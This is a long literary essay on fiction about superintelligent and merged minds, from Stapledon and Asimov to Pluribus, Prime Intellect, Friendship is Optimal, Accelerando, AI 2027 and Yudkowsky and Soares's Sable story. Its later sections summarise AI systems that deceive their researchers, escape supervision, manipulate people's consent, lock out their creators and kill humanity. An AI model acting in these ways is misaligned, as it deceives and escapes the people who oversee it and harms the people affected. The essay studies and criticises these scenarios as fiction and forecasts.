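The Joined are eager to please Carol, and they will not cut into her body without permission. But she learns that they have secretly taken eggs she once had frozen and are using them to develop a way of converting her. They seek her consent for medical procedures but not for joining, which she most wants to refuse. Another immune person, a young Peruvian woman named Kusimayu, does agree to join. The other villagers, already part of the hive mind, have been keeping up the village's customs for her benefit. As soon as she has changed, they stop singing and walk away from the village.

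*Pluribus Season 2*, a preview of the next episodes, lists what the Joined appear to want. They are trying to convert the people who remain immune, and they seem to plan to spread the hive mind beyond the Earth. They also eat the dead. The wish to spread looks like a final goal, but it came from the virus, so it is weak evidence about what billions of human minds would want if they became one without the virus.

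The first season ends with Carol joining forces with Manousos, another immune survivor, and receiving an atomic bomb. *Apple TV's Sci-fi Masterpiece Finally Starts Filming Season 2* gives 1 November 2026 as the start of production and suggests that new episodes may not appear until August 2028, although Apple has announced no date. It also raises the question of whether humanity would want Carol to reverse the Joining. The Joined would certainly say no, and they cannot lie, but the virus gave them that preference. Before the Joining, the same people might have refused it just as sincerely, without knowing what it was like. Neither answer settles what Carol ought to do, and Gilligan has so far not chosen between them.

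### Stapledon's cosmic mind and Dyson's question

Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937) describes the largest merger of minds in these stories, and human beings are a small part of it. An Englishman's mind leaves his body on a hillside, travels through space and joins with the minds he meets there. The last human race dies out on Neptune, but over billions of years telepathy links the inhabitants of whole worlds, then of galaxies, and finally of about half the galaxies in existence. The members keep living their own lives while they take part in the common mind, so they lose much less than the children in Clarke's *Childhood's End*.

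Long before that, the united worlds of our galaxy try to expand. They tap the stars for energy, steer them, and launch one towards a neighbouring galaxy as a messenger. The star explodes and destroys its planets, and other stars soon do the same. The worlds discover that the stars are conscious, move in a kind of sacred dance, and are horrified when pushed out of it. The worlds then stop taking energy from the stars and moving them, even though the stars go on destroying planets for a long time. Superintelligences in this fiction rarely halt their own expansion because they have learned that somebody else is being hurt.

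Stars and planets eventually make peace and work together toward what Stapledon calls the further awakening of the spirit. He presents this as the ultimate purpose of all awakened minds, which they inevitably adopt because it is part of their deepest nature. Few novelists have contradicted the orthogonality thesis so directly. His galaxy also contains brilliant minds with other aims, but he treats them as confused or not yet awake. If a mind counts as awakened only once it has the right purpose, then all awakened minds share that purpose by definition, and we can't use his claim to predict the goals of superintelligence in general.

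The cosmic mind that forms at the end of *Star Maker* has few resources. Most stars have burned out, and the peoples of the remaining planets kill themselves one by one so that others can use the material of their worlds. The survivors live inside hollowed dead stars and put their remaining effort into one attempt to perceive the Star Maker, the being who made the universe. They succeed for a moment. The cosmic mind hopes for love, but the Star Maker regards it as an artist regards a finished work, with pleasure, a clear view of its faults and eagerness to begin the next one. The mind protests, then decides that it is enough to have been a rough sketch for something better. It lives on for ages, out of a hunger for experience and loyalty to the spirit, until its energy is gone.

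The Star Maker, Stapledon's most powerful being, has unlimited means but a goal he can complete. He makes one universe after another, learning from each and outgrowing it, until a final one satisfies him, although some creatures in it suffer with no consolation and the narrator is appalled.

The physicist Freeman Dyson took up the same subject in 1979, when he published calculations meant to show that intelligence could survive almost forever in an expanding universe if it used energy sparingly. In his book *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), he imagined mind spreading through the whole universe and asked, "What will mind choose to do when it informs and controls the universe?" The science journalist John Horgan quotes the question in Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* and traces Dyson's musings to Stapledon. Dyson thought people could not hope to answer the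 question, which he regarded as theology because he drew no clear line between God and a mind that had grown beyond human comprehension.

He told Horgan he guessed that such a mind would keep looking for knowledge and never run out of it. He relied on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. The theorem implies an endless supply of mathematical problems, but it gives no reason to think that a mind would want to spend eternity on them. Stapledon's Odd John, for example, gave up mathematics as a small boy because he had had enough of it.

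Horgan contrasts Dyson's scientist with Stapledon's artist, a cosmic mind that makes universes. This confuses two characters in *Star Maker*. The artist is the Star Maker, while the mind that began as creatures like us grows out of stars and planets, makes no universes, and spends its last energy trying to understand where it came from. In that respect, it is closer to Dyson's scientist than Horgan's contrast suggests.

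### A goal that never changes and minds that leave at once

In "The Last Question" (1956), Isaac Asimov combined the knowledge-seeker and the maker of universes in a single machine. Two drunk technicians in 2061 are celebrating because a giant computer, Multivac, has solved the Earth's energy supply problem. One of them points out that even the stars will burn out. To settle a five-dollar bet, they ask Multivac whether anyone could ever massively decrease the entropy of the universe, reversing the process that gradually makes its energy useless. Multivac prints that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer.

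In Asimov's "The Last Question," people keep asking increasingly powerful computers whether entropy can be reversed, as two technicians first did. They ask at intervals that stretch to billions of years, and the answer barely changes even as the machines improve beyond recognition. Each of the later machines designs its own successor, so the story contains a slow version of Good's loop. Boing Boing's *Asimov's favorite story* reports that he wrote it in a single sitting.

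Humans drive the expansion in this story. They spread through the galaxy, become immortal and double their numbers every ten years. Two officials work out that at this rate people will fill the known universe in ten thousand years. Their estimate is far too long, because a population that filled one galaxy and doubled every ten years would fill a trillion galaxies in about four centuries. The computer, now called AC, grows too, but only to help answer people's questions. It does its most important thinking after matter and energy are gone and there is nothing left for anyone to take.

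At the close of "The Last Question", the remaining human minds, by now a single consciousness called Man, ask once more whether entropy can be reversed and then fuse with AC. Asimov says that each loses its identity in a way that is somehow a gain. They seem willing, though their universe is dying and they have nowhere else to go. AC cannot let its consciousness end until it has answered the question. After an immense interval it learns how to reverse entropy, but nobody is left to tell, so it decides to demonstrate the answer by saying "Let there be light", and there is light.

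Naomi Cooperman's *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer* describes Multivac as a machine whose function is to answer questions, which explains most of its behavior. Its makers gave it a goal, half in jest, and it never replaced that goal with a better one, however intelligent it became, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis. The ending is harder to explain this way, because the technicians asked only whether something was possible, and AC did it. AC also contains every human mind that fused with it, and those minds had feared the death of the stars for as long as they had known about it. The new universe may be their wish as much as the machine's answer. But AC had nobody to tell the answer to, which implies that those minds were no longer present as persons.

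The Culture novels by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks describe a rich galactic society run by Minds, artificial intelligences far beyond human ability. Civilisations in these books can Sublime, or leave ordinary physical existence for another realm. Some writers outside fiction have supposed that real advanced civilisations might do something similar. In *Look to Windward* (2000), Banks explains that Minds always carry traces of the society that built them. But the review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) reports that a mind built without this cultural baggage, a "Perfect AI", always and immediately chooses to Sublime. The Culture, almost alone, takes this as something close to "a personal insult".

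Banks states this as a general rule in a passage of background, and never shows such a machine being switched on. Asimov's machine keeps only the purpose people gave it, whereas Banks's machines are given none and still all make the same choice. Banks implies that intelligence is enough for them to find a reason to go. If great intelligence added no goals of its own, a mind without any should do nothing, or whatever some accident in its construction inclined it to do.

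The possible reasons depend on what "no baggage" means. A machine that can choose must prefer some things to others. Its builders may have removed loyalty and affection but kept curiosity, and the machine would then leave because curiosity was its only remaining motive. Or the Sublime may be so good that any unprejudiced mind would want it. Banks barely describes the Sublime, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right. In both authors' work, any lasting concern with human affairs comes from the machines' makers.

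*The Culture novels as a dystopia*, an essay hostile to the Culture, argues that its Minds refuse to Sublime because the values of the founding Minds are locked in. The passage about perfect AIs supports the factual part of this argument, since it attributes staying to upbringing. Whether this is lock-in or loyalty depends on whether one approves of what the Minds stay to do. Horgan, in *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, quotes Banks on the imaginary universes the Minds explore for pleasure, and treats the Sublime as the highest level of this pastime. But the Minds can explore those universes while still running ships and habitats, work they would give up if they Sublimed.

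Subliming looks less serene in other parts of *Look to Windward*. Some of the Chelgrians, a species with a rigid caste system, have Sublimed and still run a heaven for their dead. After the Culture's meddling sets off a civil war that kills five billion Chelgrians, the Sublimed refuse to admit the war dead until an equal number of Culture citizens have died. They have left the physical world but kept their caste loyalties and their desire for revenge. The Mind that the Chelgrians plan to destroy is grieving over an earlier war. It foils the attack, then chooses to die rather than Sublime or go on living.

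*The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) follows a whole people, the Gzilt, in the last days before they Sublime. They go together because individuals who enter the Sublime alone tend to dissolve in it. They have also voted to go, and theirs is the most orderly consent in any of these works. But the Minds learn that the Gzilt's holy book, which has shaped their confidence in their destiny, began as an alien's experiment. The Minds keep this secret, so the Gzilt go willingly but without knowing a fact that might have changed some of their votes.

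### Merger, departure and the people left behind

Merger and departure have a reputation for coming together, largely because of *Childhood's End*. The seven works bear this out only in part.

| Work | Do separate minds merge? | Does the new mind leave? | What onlookers learn about its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brain Wave* | No | Yes | Nearly everything, from people they know |
| *Childhood's End* | Yes | Yes | Karellen's guesses |
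| *Blood Music* | Yes | Yes | What the cells explain before they go |
| *Pluribus* | Yes | Not so far | Truthful answers that leave a good deal out |
| *Star Maker* | Yes, but members keep their own lives | No, it dies with its universe | A vision that the narrator half remembers |
| "The Last Question" | Yes | It outlasts one universe and starts another | Nothing, because nobody is left |
| The Culture novels | Not necessarily | Yes | Very little |

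Only Clarke and Bear have a complete merger followed by a complete departure, though Subliming comes close because whole societies usually go at once. The plots link merger and departure in practical ways, although critics often read these endings as religious. A single mind has little use for homes, farms and cities, which exist for people with separate bodies. Horgan observes in his essay for Scientific American that power, freedom and love are social goals, which become irrelevant if all minds merge into one. A mind that has absorbed everyone at home has to look elsewhere if it still wants company. Clarke's children go to the Overmind, the only mind in the novel that could match them.

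Departure also spares the author from describing the new mind's later life, as a fall does in the stories of one enhanced person. Stapledon described his cosmic mind for several chapters and had his narrator apologise repeatedly that human language was failing him. Gilligan needs the Joined to stay, since his series consists largely of Carol arguing with them, and he solves the problem of portraying them by having them speak through one pleasant person at a time. Because authors have this practical reason to write departures, such endings are weak evidence that superintelligent minds would lose interest in the Earth.

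The more human the departing minds remain, the more the people left behind can learn about them. Brock can understand the emigrants in *Brain Wave* because they are still people. In *Childhood's End*, Jan Rodricks describes the end of the Earth to the Overlords as it happens, and he can tell them what the light looks like but not what the children want. In *The Hydrogen Sonata*, a Mind has returned from the Sublime but cannot give the others a useful account of it. The Overlords are the most persistent onlookers. They have watched other species change before humanity and study each case in the hope of understanding it, but Karellen still has only a theory.

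## Stories in which a machine intelligence decides what becomes of humans

The machine in Asimov's "The Last Question" gets its purpose from a bet between two drunk technicians, and their careless wording does no harm. Programmers fare worse in other writers' stories, where someone gives a machine a goal, or neglects to, and the machine then grows powerful enough for that choice to decide what happens to everyone.

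### Prime Intellect and the prevention of harm

Roger Williams, an American programmer, wrote his novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and published it online in 2002. In it, a computer scientist named Lawrence builds Prime Intellect, a thinking computer designed to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids it to harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

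ChipTec, the company that owns the hardware, threatens to take the machine apart unless it proves useful. Prime Intellect therefore studies Williams's fictional Correlation Effect, which carries signals between its chips faster than light. In less than a minute it develops a new theory of physics that lets it move and alter matter at any distance.

Lawrence sees the danger and dictates three more rules. The machine accepts the first two, which forbid it to alter a human being without permission or to interpret the contents of a human mind to predict what the person will do. The third would forbid it to use any technology to manipulate a person's surroundings without permission. The machine rejects this rule because it conflicts with something the First Law is already making it do.

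In a nearby hospital, a nurse has given a huge overdose of morphine to Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and has cancer in every organ. Prime Intellect restarts her heart, then removes every molecule of the drug and the tumours. It doesn't notice that removing the morphine has brought back her pain. It can't watch over her and study medicine at the same time, so it copies its circuits into spare silicon and becomes many times more powerful. Greater intelligence is at first an instrumental goal, a means of treating one patient. The improved machine reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline's underlying problem is old age, which will kill everyone else too unless something stops it. The same day, it replaces every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one because it sees no good reason to let nuclear weapons exist.

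Prime Intellect keeps finding further harms to prevent, where a human doctor would eventually stop, if only from exhaustion. Williams writes in his jacket copy that Lawrence "had not realized how much harm his super-intelligent creation could perceive". In an event that the characters call the Change, Prime Intellect moves humanity into a simulated world, Cyberspace, where it can undo any injury and bring back anyone who dies. On the TV Tropes page for *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, fans who catalogue plot devices class this world as a "Lotus-Eater Machine", their term for a false paradise that keeps people in.

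Four hundred other planets had life at the time of the Change. Prime Intellect has stored their inhabitants in an inactive state and refuses to revive them, since they might one day learn to do to humans what it has done to them. Lawrence calls this a very small risk of a very great harm. When he built the machine, he defined "human" in a way that left out animals and aliens, so it gives the aliens' interests no weight, and even that very small risk outweighs them.

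Nearly six hundred years later, Caroline is young again and has spent much of that time having herself killed for sport. When she learns about the aliens, she welds together a boat and crosses an ocean six thousand kilometres wide to tell Lawrence what she thinks of him. She finds him on an island, tired. His machine locked him out long ago, so he can only watch its reasoning, not change it.

Lawrence shows her how Prime Intellect decides whether to act. It calculates how seriously an act would affect people under one of the Laws, then divides this by the effect of not acting. Once the result falls below one, the machine has to act. Lawrence's screen shows 4.6 for reversing the Change.

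The number used to be far higher. Some people have turned themselves into animals or given up bodies altogether. Others have had the machine stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and now do nothing else. One of these is AnneMarie Davis, Caroline's former nurse. When Caroline drove her to it, the number immediately dropped from 37 to about 12. If AnneMarie is no longer human, the Change has in effect killed her. The stranger people become, the more human the stored aliens look, so the wrong done to the aliens has started to count as well.

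Lawrence explains that the machine no longer has any firm test for a human being. It treats a human as something that started in a human body and keeps giving the machine things to do. Caroline objects that this definition is circular, then uses it. She tells Prime Intellect that she has not been human since the Change, because a human needs something to struggle against, and the number falls to 3.8. She says that AnneMarie and those like her can never recover, and the number falls to 3.2. She argues that anyone who finds this pleasure is lost for good, and that given eternity everyone will find it, so the Change must eventually end more lives than it saved. The number settles at 1.12. Lawrence, who has spent centuries trying to prevent this, says aloud that he agrees with her. Then he orders the machine to stimulate his own brain, and the number falls to 0.999.

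Caroline's argument is weaker than its effect suggests. If a fixed share of people give in to a temptation every year, everyone eventually will, but the share need not stay fixed. After AnneMarie's case, Prime Intellect began requiring time limits in the contracts that let people stage their own deaths, and it might have found a similar limit for pleasure. Caroline wins because the machine has to act on its current estimate and nobody is there to argue the other side.

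Prime Intellect must reverse the Change but lacks the resources to do it, so it breaks down. Caroline and Lawrence wake as naked adolescents on an Earth with forests and wolves, where only the basements of ChipTec's buildings remain. Lawrence believes he has killed the rest of humanity. Caroline had hoped that the four hundred worlds might start again, but neither of them can find out whether they did. She teaches him to live by hunting and gathering, and they set off on foot for Arkansas. They have children, grow old and die.

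In *Technical Background*, an essay on his website, Williams says that he likes technology and has no wish to join his two survivors, so he isn't offering their life as a cure. He also says that he did not really agree with the novel's depressing point about work when he wrote it. Somebody who carves a spear and eats the deer can see what the carving was for, and when the spear breaks there is another to make. Prime Intellect permanently ends the need for such work. Williams calls the book a best case for how humanity's rapid growth will end, and says that it closes with a question he has no answer to.

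*Prime Intellect and the Singularity* traces the fault to the machine's goals. The Three Laws serve people's immediate desires without distinguishing a passing task from a lasting purpose, and Lawrence built the machine so that he could not correct it afterwards. The essay also suggests a different ending, an unwritten ninth chapter in which Caroline and Lawrence wake up in Cyberspace. The machine would turn out to have arranged their hard life on Earth after learning that people don't always ask for what they need. Williams later planned a sequel on that assumption. The extra chapter would turn a collapse ending into a custody ending, in which the machine had been pursuing its original goal all along.

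### Two rules for looking after people

*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), written under the name Iceman, is fan fiction based on the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*. The toy company Hasbro hires a games studio to make an online game set in the cartoon's world, Equestria. According to TV Tropes, the studio's head, an AI expert named Hanna, builds an artificial version of the ruling pony, Princess Celestia, and gives it a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. Fans call the machine CelestAI.

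CelestAI first runs the game and gets to know its players. She then invents uploading and invites people to emigrate to Equestria, where each lives as a pony in surroundings designed to suit them. As they leave, the economy outside collapses, which gives everyone else more reason to follow. More computers can always give the minds in Equestria longer and richer lives, so CelestAI converts the Earth into computers, and then the planets of other stars.

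| | Prime Intellect | CelestAI |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Let no human come to harm, then obey humans | Satisfy human values through friendship and ponies |
| Consent | Nobody agrees to the Change | Each person has to agree to uploading |
| Reading minds | Forbidden | Essential to the job |
| Who counts as human | Whatever began in a human body, with growing doubt at the edges | Whatever fits a definition that never changes |
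| Animals and aliens | Excluded, and the aliens are in storage | Excluded, and their planets become raw material |
| Ending | Collapse, or custody if the ninth chapter exists | Custody for humans and expansion everywhere else |

Hanna and Lawrence both try to protect people, but from opposite dangers. Lawrence keeps his machine out of human minds but fails to stop it from acting on people without asking. Hanna requires her machine, CelestAI, to get consent, but lets it learn whatever it can about the people it asks. TV Tropes points out that CelestAI understands psychology well enough, and has enough influence over events, to get almost anyone to agree. She does this to Lars, a reluctant colleague of Hanna's, so his consent is worth very little even though she never breaks her rule.

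The rule that Prime Intellect rejects, a ban on manipulating a person's surroundings without permission, would have blocked much of what both machines later do. It would also have left Caroline to die, since she is unconscious and cannot give permission. Lawrence needs a rule that allows a rescue without also allowing the machine to remake the world, but he can't think of one in those few minutes.

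The requirement for ponies limits what people can become. Hasbro wanted a product that fitted its brand, so everyone in Equestria is a pony, and CelestAI meets their other wishes only in ways that involve friendship and ponies. In Cyberspace, people can take any shape or none, because the Second Law makes Prime Intellect carry out their orders. CelestAI can satisfy someone who mainly wants to stay human, or to be left alone, only after changing that person's values or what they will settle for.

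Wording also decides what happens to beings that the definition of a human leaves out. Prime Intellect has to make sure that the aliens never threaten anybody. Storing them is enough for that, and they could in principle live again. CelestAI isn't hostile to aliens, but she can always use more matter. Late in the story she finds planets that give off complicated radio signals, checks them for humans, finds none and takes the planets apart for their matter, killing the aliens who live there.

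These stories also raise the question of whether a machine should be able to revise its definition of a human being. Prime Intellect can, and two people talk it into destroying itself in a few minutes. No argument could persuade CelestAI that the senders of those signals deserved to live, because her definition is fixed. A revisable definition gives the excluded some hope but makes the machine easier to overthrow, while a fixed one makes the machine dependable for the people it covers and leaves everyone else without hope. Neither story offers a definition that avoids both problems, and neither programmer had considered aliens as a practical matter.

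Readers disagree about how bad CelestAI's universe is. According to TV Tropes, some had to be told that Iceman meant it as cosmic horror and not as a pleasant daydream. A contributor to *Friendship is Optimal*, a thread on the forum for a science fiction setting called the Eldraeverse, says that most humans go on existing as recognisable descendants of themselves, with their values satisfied, and calls them absurdly lucky compared with most people who meddle in making gods. Both are right, because the contributor is judging what happens to the humans, while a reader who finds the story horrifying may be thinking of what happens to the planets.

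*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the fan fiction site FIMFiction, raises a more technical objection. It argues that no existing system resembles CelestAI, because none has a utility function, a formula that scores every possible state of the world and that the machine tries to maximize. Language models do not get their aims from one sentence typed in by a programmer. The post also claims that such systems are not agents at all, but that claim has dated faster because companies now sell AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. If the objection about utility functions holds, the moral about careful wording applies less directly to current AI, although developers still have to write down what they want from a model and can still leave somebody out.

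### Minds that outgrow the jobs people gave them

In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), nobody writes a rule for the superintelligences to follow. The novel joins nine stories about three generations of one family, beginning with Manfred Macx, who supports himself by giving away profitable ideas. In the first story, he helps some uploaded lobsters escape human interference. By the end of the century, the inner solar system belongs to minds the remaining humans call the Vile Offspring, which grew out of enhanced people and automated companies.

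They get their goals from competition. A company or a mind that gathers resources quickly displaces one that doesn't, whatever its founders intended. After enough rounds, the survivors behave as if growth were their only goal. Manfred, who hoped to abolish scarcity, ends up among the people who cannot support themselves.

The Offspring trade under a system called Economics 2.0, in which elaborate models of what each party wants replace money. Unaltered humans cannot follow it, and those who alter their minds enough to take part stop being human in any familiar sense. The usual economic reason to expect a niche for slower people, that faster ones have limited time, does not apply to minds that can copy themselves. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by paying the secretary to type, because her own hours are limited. A human body also takes up matter and sunlight that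 could run many faster minds, so what people can earn falls below the cost of keeping them alive. When Manfred's daughter Amber comes home from an interstellar voyage, she finds that she is bankrupt and that intelligent bailiffs have arrived to repossess her.

The Offspring take the planets apart too, one after another. To them, planets are wasteful because nearly all of a planet's mass is buried where it does nothing, and the Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. They turn the rubble into thin computing elements that orbit the Sun in nested shells. The inner shells run on sunlight, and each shell further out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Engineers call this hypothetical structure a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls.

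Stross has an unusual explanation for why such minds don't fill the galaxy: they cannot bear to lose their connections, and a mind that left its star would become slow, ignorant and alone. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth's orbit. To a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, that delay would feel like sixteen years. The wormhole router that Amber visits orbits a brown dwarf three light years away, and a message sent there at the speed of light would seem to take three million years. The wormholes help travellers, but they carry far too little data for a mind used to the inside of a Matrioshka brain.

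This explains well enough why one mind would stay at home, but it's less clear why none of them sends out simple machines to take other stars apart. The novel doesn't depend on an answer, because other species have already built Matrioshka brains throughout the galaxies. Amber's crew gets trapped in one whose builders have vanished, perhaps killed by their own creations. Predatory software corporations live in the ruins and use visitors as currency. If this is typical, competition destroys the winners too.

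The book is funny, but Stross later used his blog to correct the many readers who took it as cheerful. Most of humanity dies in the background, he wrote, and the Offspring then bring people back arbitrarily and in mutilated form, while humans as such have become "a fat, slow-moving, tasty resource". The survivors live in cities floating in Saturn's atmosphere, where Amber stands for election on a promise to leave before the Offspring reach them, and loses. The lobsters, who have prospered in space, give her supporters passage anyway in return for work as explorers. Centuries later, the refugees have settled around the brown dwarf. In the last chapter, the family's robot cat, Aineko, returns with an offer for Manfred and promises to leave them all alone for good if he accepts. Aineko is a superintelligence that has been steering the family for most of the novel, and it chose to look like a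 pet because people are easier to manage when they think they are talking to one.

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), the machines advance much further than Stross's and do much less damage. Theodore Twombly, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, buys an operating system advertised as an intuitive being that will listen to him and know him. It names itself Samantha. Her makers built her to learn from experience as well as to help, and learning gradually takes priority over helping. She sorts Theodore's email, falls in love with him, wishes for a body, and then becomes glad not to have one. She and other operating systems recreate a dead philosopher, Alan Watts, and talk to him in ways she can't describe to Theodore. They write an upgrade that lets them run without matter.

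Theodore discovers that Samantha is talking to 8,316 others while she talks to him, and that she is in love with 641 of them. She insists that this doesn't make her love him less. Soon after, all the operating systems leave. Samantha compares her life with him to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost infinite, and she has found herself in those spaces. Theodore writes a kind letter to his former wife and goes up to the roof with his friend Amy, whose operating system has also left.

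Nobody dies in this departure ending, and no other creature loses anything. The obvious reading is that Samantha's love was real and she outgrew it, though she was also a product designed to make her owner feel understood. She stays gentle to the end, and nothing on screen can refute a viewer who suspects that she is still doing her job. The film doesn't show what she wants in the place she goes to. Jonze has described it as a story about relationships more than about technology, and such a story has more need to show how the love affair ends than what happens to the software afterward. The operating systems also have nothing to compete for once they can do without matter. Stross's minds would have no reason to take planets apart either, if he had let them do without it.

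### Endings written as forecasts

Since 2025, people who work on the risks of AI have published their own stories and asked readers to take the plots seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It describes Good's intelligence explosion with specific dates. An invented American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI to speed up research on the next, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up.

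OpenBrain writes down the goals it wants its systems to have, but the goals they acquire depend on what training rewards. Training has rewarded Agent-4, the key system, for succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, so those are roughly its goals, and it regards the company's other instructions as annoying constraints. OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to design its successor. Researchers find evidence that Agent-4 has been deceiving them about this work, and somebody leaks their memo. In late 2027 a small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario splits at that decision.

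In the race ending they continue, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 makes itself so helpful to the government that hardly anyone wants to restrain it. The United States and China both fill special zones with robot factories. Their AIs then negotiate a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI will replace them, and the new system secretly serves a compromise between its two predecessors' goals. At first it builds around the human population, but by 2030 people are in its way, and it kills them with biological weapons that spread silently until a chemical spray triggers them. Robots scan the brains of the dead and keep the copies for study or possible revival.

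Five years later, laboratories and data centres cover the Earth's surface, and industry is spreading through the solar system. Creatures bred to be to humans what corgis are to wolves sit all day in something like an office, enthusiastically approving of whatever the machines have done. Agent-4's training rewarded human approval, among other things, and the easiest way to secure a lasting supply is to breed animals that can give nothing else. CelestAI follows her makers' instructions literally in much the same way. *AI 2027* says little about the Earth's wildlife, which presumably lost its habitat to the factories.

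In the slowdown ending, the committee isolates Agent-4, catches it lying and shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to an older system and builds new ones that have to reason in language people can read. These systems actually share their makers' goals, and they also become superintelligent. They reach a settlement with China's AI, which is not loyal to China's leaders and later helps overthrow them in a bloodless coup. People settle the solar system and become far richer than ever before. This happy result depends on how the small group that controlled the AI at the crucial moment used its alarming power over everyone else.

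Machines expand into space in both endings, but the endings differ in whose goals the machines serve. This makes the pair more informative than either story alone, though the technical facts, like the vote, were chosen for the story, and the repair of the AI's goals in the slowdown branch goes conveniently well.

AI 2027 presents its race ending, which was written first, as the most plausible continuation of the earlier part of the scenario. The other ending starts from the same branching point and follows what seemed the most likely way for humans to keep control. The scenario's stated aim is accurate prediction, and it recommends neither course, not even the one in which people survive. AI 2027 also invited others to write competing scenarios and offered prizes for good ones. Every added detail makes a whole story, including this one, less likely to come true. Researchers have since used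 the scenario as material for testing AI models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued for years that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) includes a story, with no alternative ending, about how the attempt might fail. An invented company, Galvanic, gives its new AI, Sable, an enormous amount of computing power to work on famous mathematical problems. Training has made Sable extremely good at solving problems, but it has also left Sable with wants that nobody chose. Yudkowsky and Soares leave these wants mostly undescribed because they think the plot would be much the same with different ones.

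Sable works out that it could get more of what it wants without Galvanic's supervision. It escapes to other computers, collects money and recruits human helpers, few of whom know what they are working for. It can't kill everyone yet, because people run the power stations and chip factories. Instead it releases a virus that causes cancer across the world. People give AI more and more computing power to search for treatments, and build robots to replace the workers who have died. Once the robots can keep the machines running by themselves, Sable no longer needs people. It makes itself vastly more intelligent, everyone dies, and its industry uses the oceans as coolant until they boil away. It then sets out for other stars.

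In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending "our actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They think it is hard to predict which technologies a superintelligence would develop, and they call their own choices speculative, but they find it easier to predict that it would push its technology close to the physical limits. So they looked for ideas near those limits. These include artificial versions of the protein factories inside living cells, and botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest biological substances known, which drones no bigger than insects might deliver. The page also describes star lifting, in which a machine draws hydrogen out of a star and fuses it in a reactor that could capture almost all the energy the star would have wasted.

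The list also includes a vast computer powered by a star, so Yudkowsky and Soares start with much the same engineering as Stross, but they draw the opposite conclusion about distance. Stross's minds stay where they can communicate well, whereas Sable's descendants keep spreading for hundreds of millions of years, until they may meet aliens expanding from elsewhere. The page cites work on this by the economist Robin Hanson, who has tried to explain why we see no such civilisations yet. Any species that Sable's descendants reached before it could defend itself would lose its future because of a distant company's actions.

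The two authors also say that it doesn't matter how close to the limits a superintelligence could get. They wrote the chapter partly to convey how much people stand to lose. They think such a disaster would very probably spread beyond one planet, and they hope the stars will one day be full of "love and wonder and joy". Conveying that scale is a reasonable purpose for a story, and the physics serves it well. But the physics only shows what Sable could do. Whether it would want to boil an ocean depends on its goals, and the story relies on the rest of the book for the argument about those.

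## How critics, philosophers and scholars of religion read these stories

Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to take Sable's plans literally, as a guess about what a superintelligence would do. Literary critics more often ask what a godlike mind in a story stands for. Some say it stands for the God of the Bible or the market economy. Others think these stories are about losing the body, or doubt that anyone can write truthfully about such a mind. Whether we read a character literally or as a symbol affects what an ending can tell us about goals, because a symbolic character's goals may come from whatever it stands for.

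### Apocalypse and salvation

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, contributed most to the religious reading. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compared popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, which describe how God will end the present world. He found that believers in both feel trapped in a corrupt world and expect a perfect one to replace it soon, which they will enter in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the corruption is in the human body, which is slow, forgetful and mortal, and the perfect world is one of machines and software, where minds need not die.

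*The Intelligent Universe*, a report in the magazine *Maisonneuve* on the movement around Kurzweil, quotes his prediction that the universe's "dumb matter" will become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, told the magazine that he wouldn't hesitate to annihilate himself in favour of "some amazing superbeing". The novelist Ken MacLeod mocked such hopes as "the Rapture of the Nerds", a reference to the Christian belief that Christ will lift the faithful out of the world before it ends.

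Geraci wrote mainly about nonfiction, but his pattern fits several of the endings. Clarke's Overlords look like devils and arrive shortly before the end of the world. Asimov's "The Last Question" ends with the computer speaking God's first words in Genesis. Bear's cells preserve the people they absorb, which is close to a resurrection, and *Blood Music* ends with the assurance that nothing is lost or forgotten.

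*Childhood's End* differs from a traditional apocalypse on the point that matters most for goals, which is justice. In the traditional story, God rewards the faithful and punishes their oppressors, and the people he saves remain themselves. The Overmind takes the children because they are able to change, leaves their blameless parents to die, and may not preserve any child as a person. In Stapledon's *Star Maker*, the cosmic mind hopes for its maker's love, but its maker appraises it as an artist appraises his work. Both novels keep the scale of an apocalypse but drop its justice, and critics will miss this if they note only the resemblance.

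Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009), a half-joking essay on Stross, compares *Accelerando* with the work of G. W. F. Hegel, who saw history as a universal spirit gradually coming to know itself. In the novel, the matter of the solar system becomes conscious and passes beyond human understanding. For Hegel, the final goal of the resulting minds would be self-knowledge, but Stross's Vile Offspring spend their time trading and show little interest in it.

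Such resemblances are weak evidence for the religious reading because they are easy to find. Almost any story in which an old world ends and people enter a better one will look like an apocalypse, including a story about a revolution. Religious origins also don't make an idea false. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion should be judged on its merits, whatever his readers hope to gain from it.

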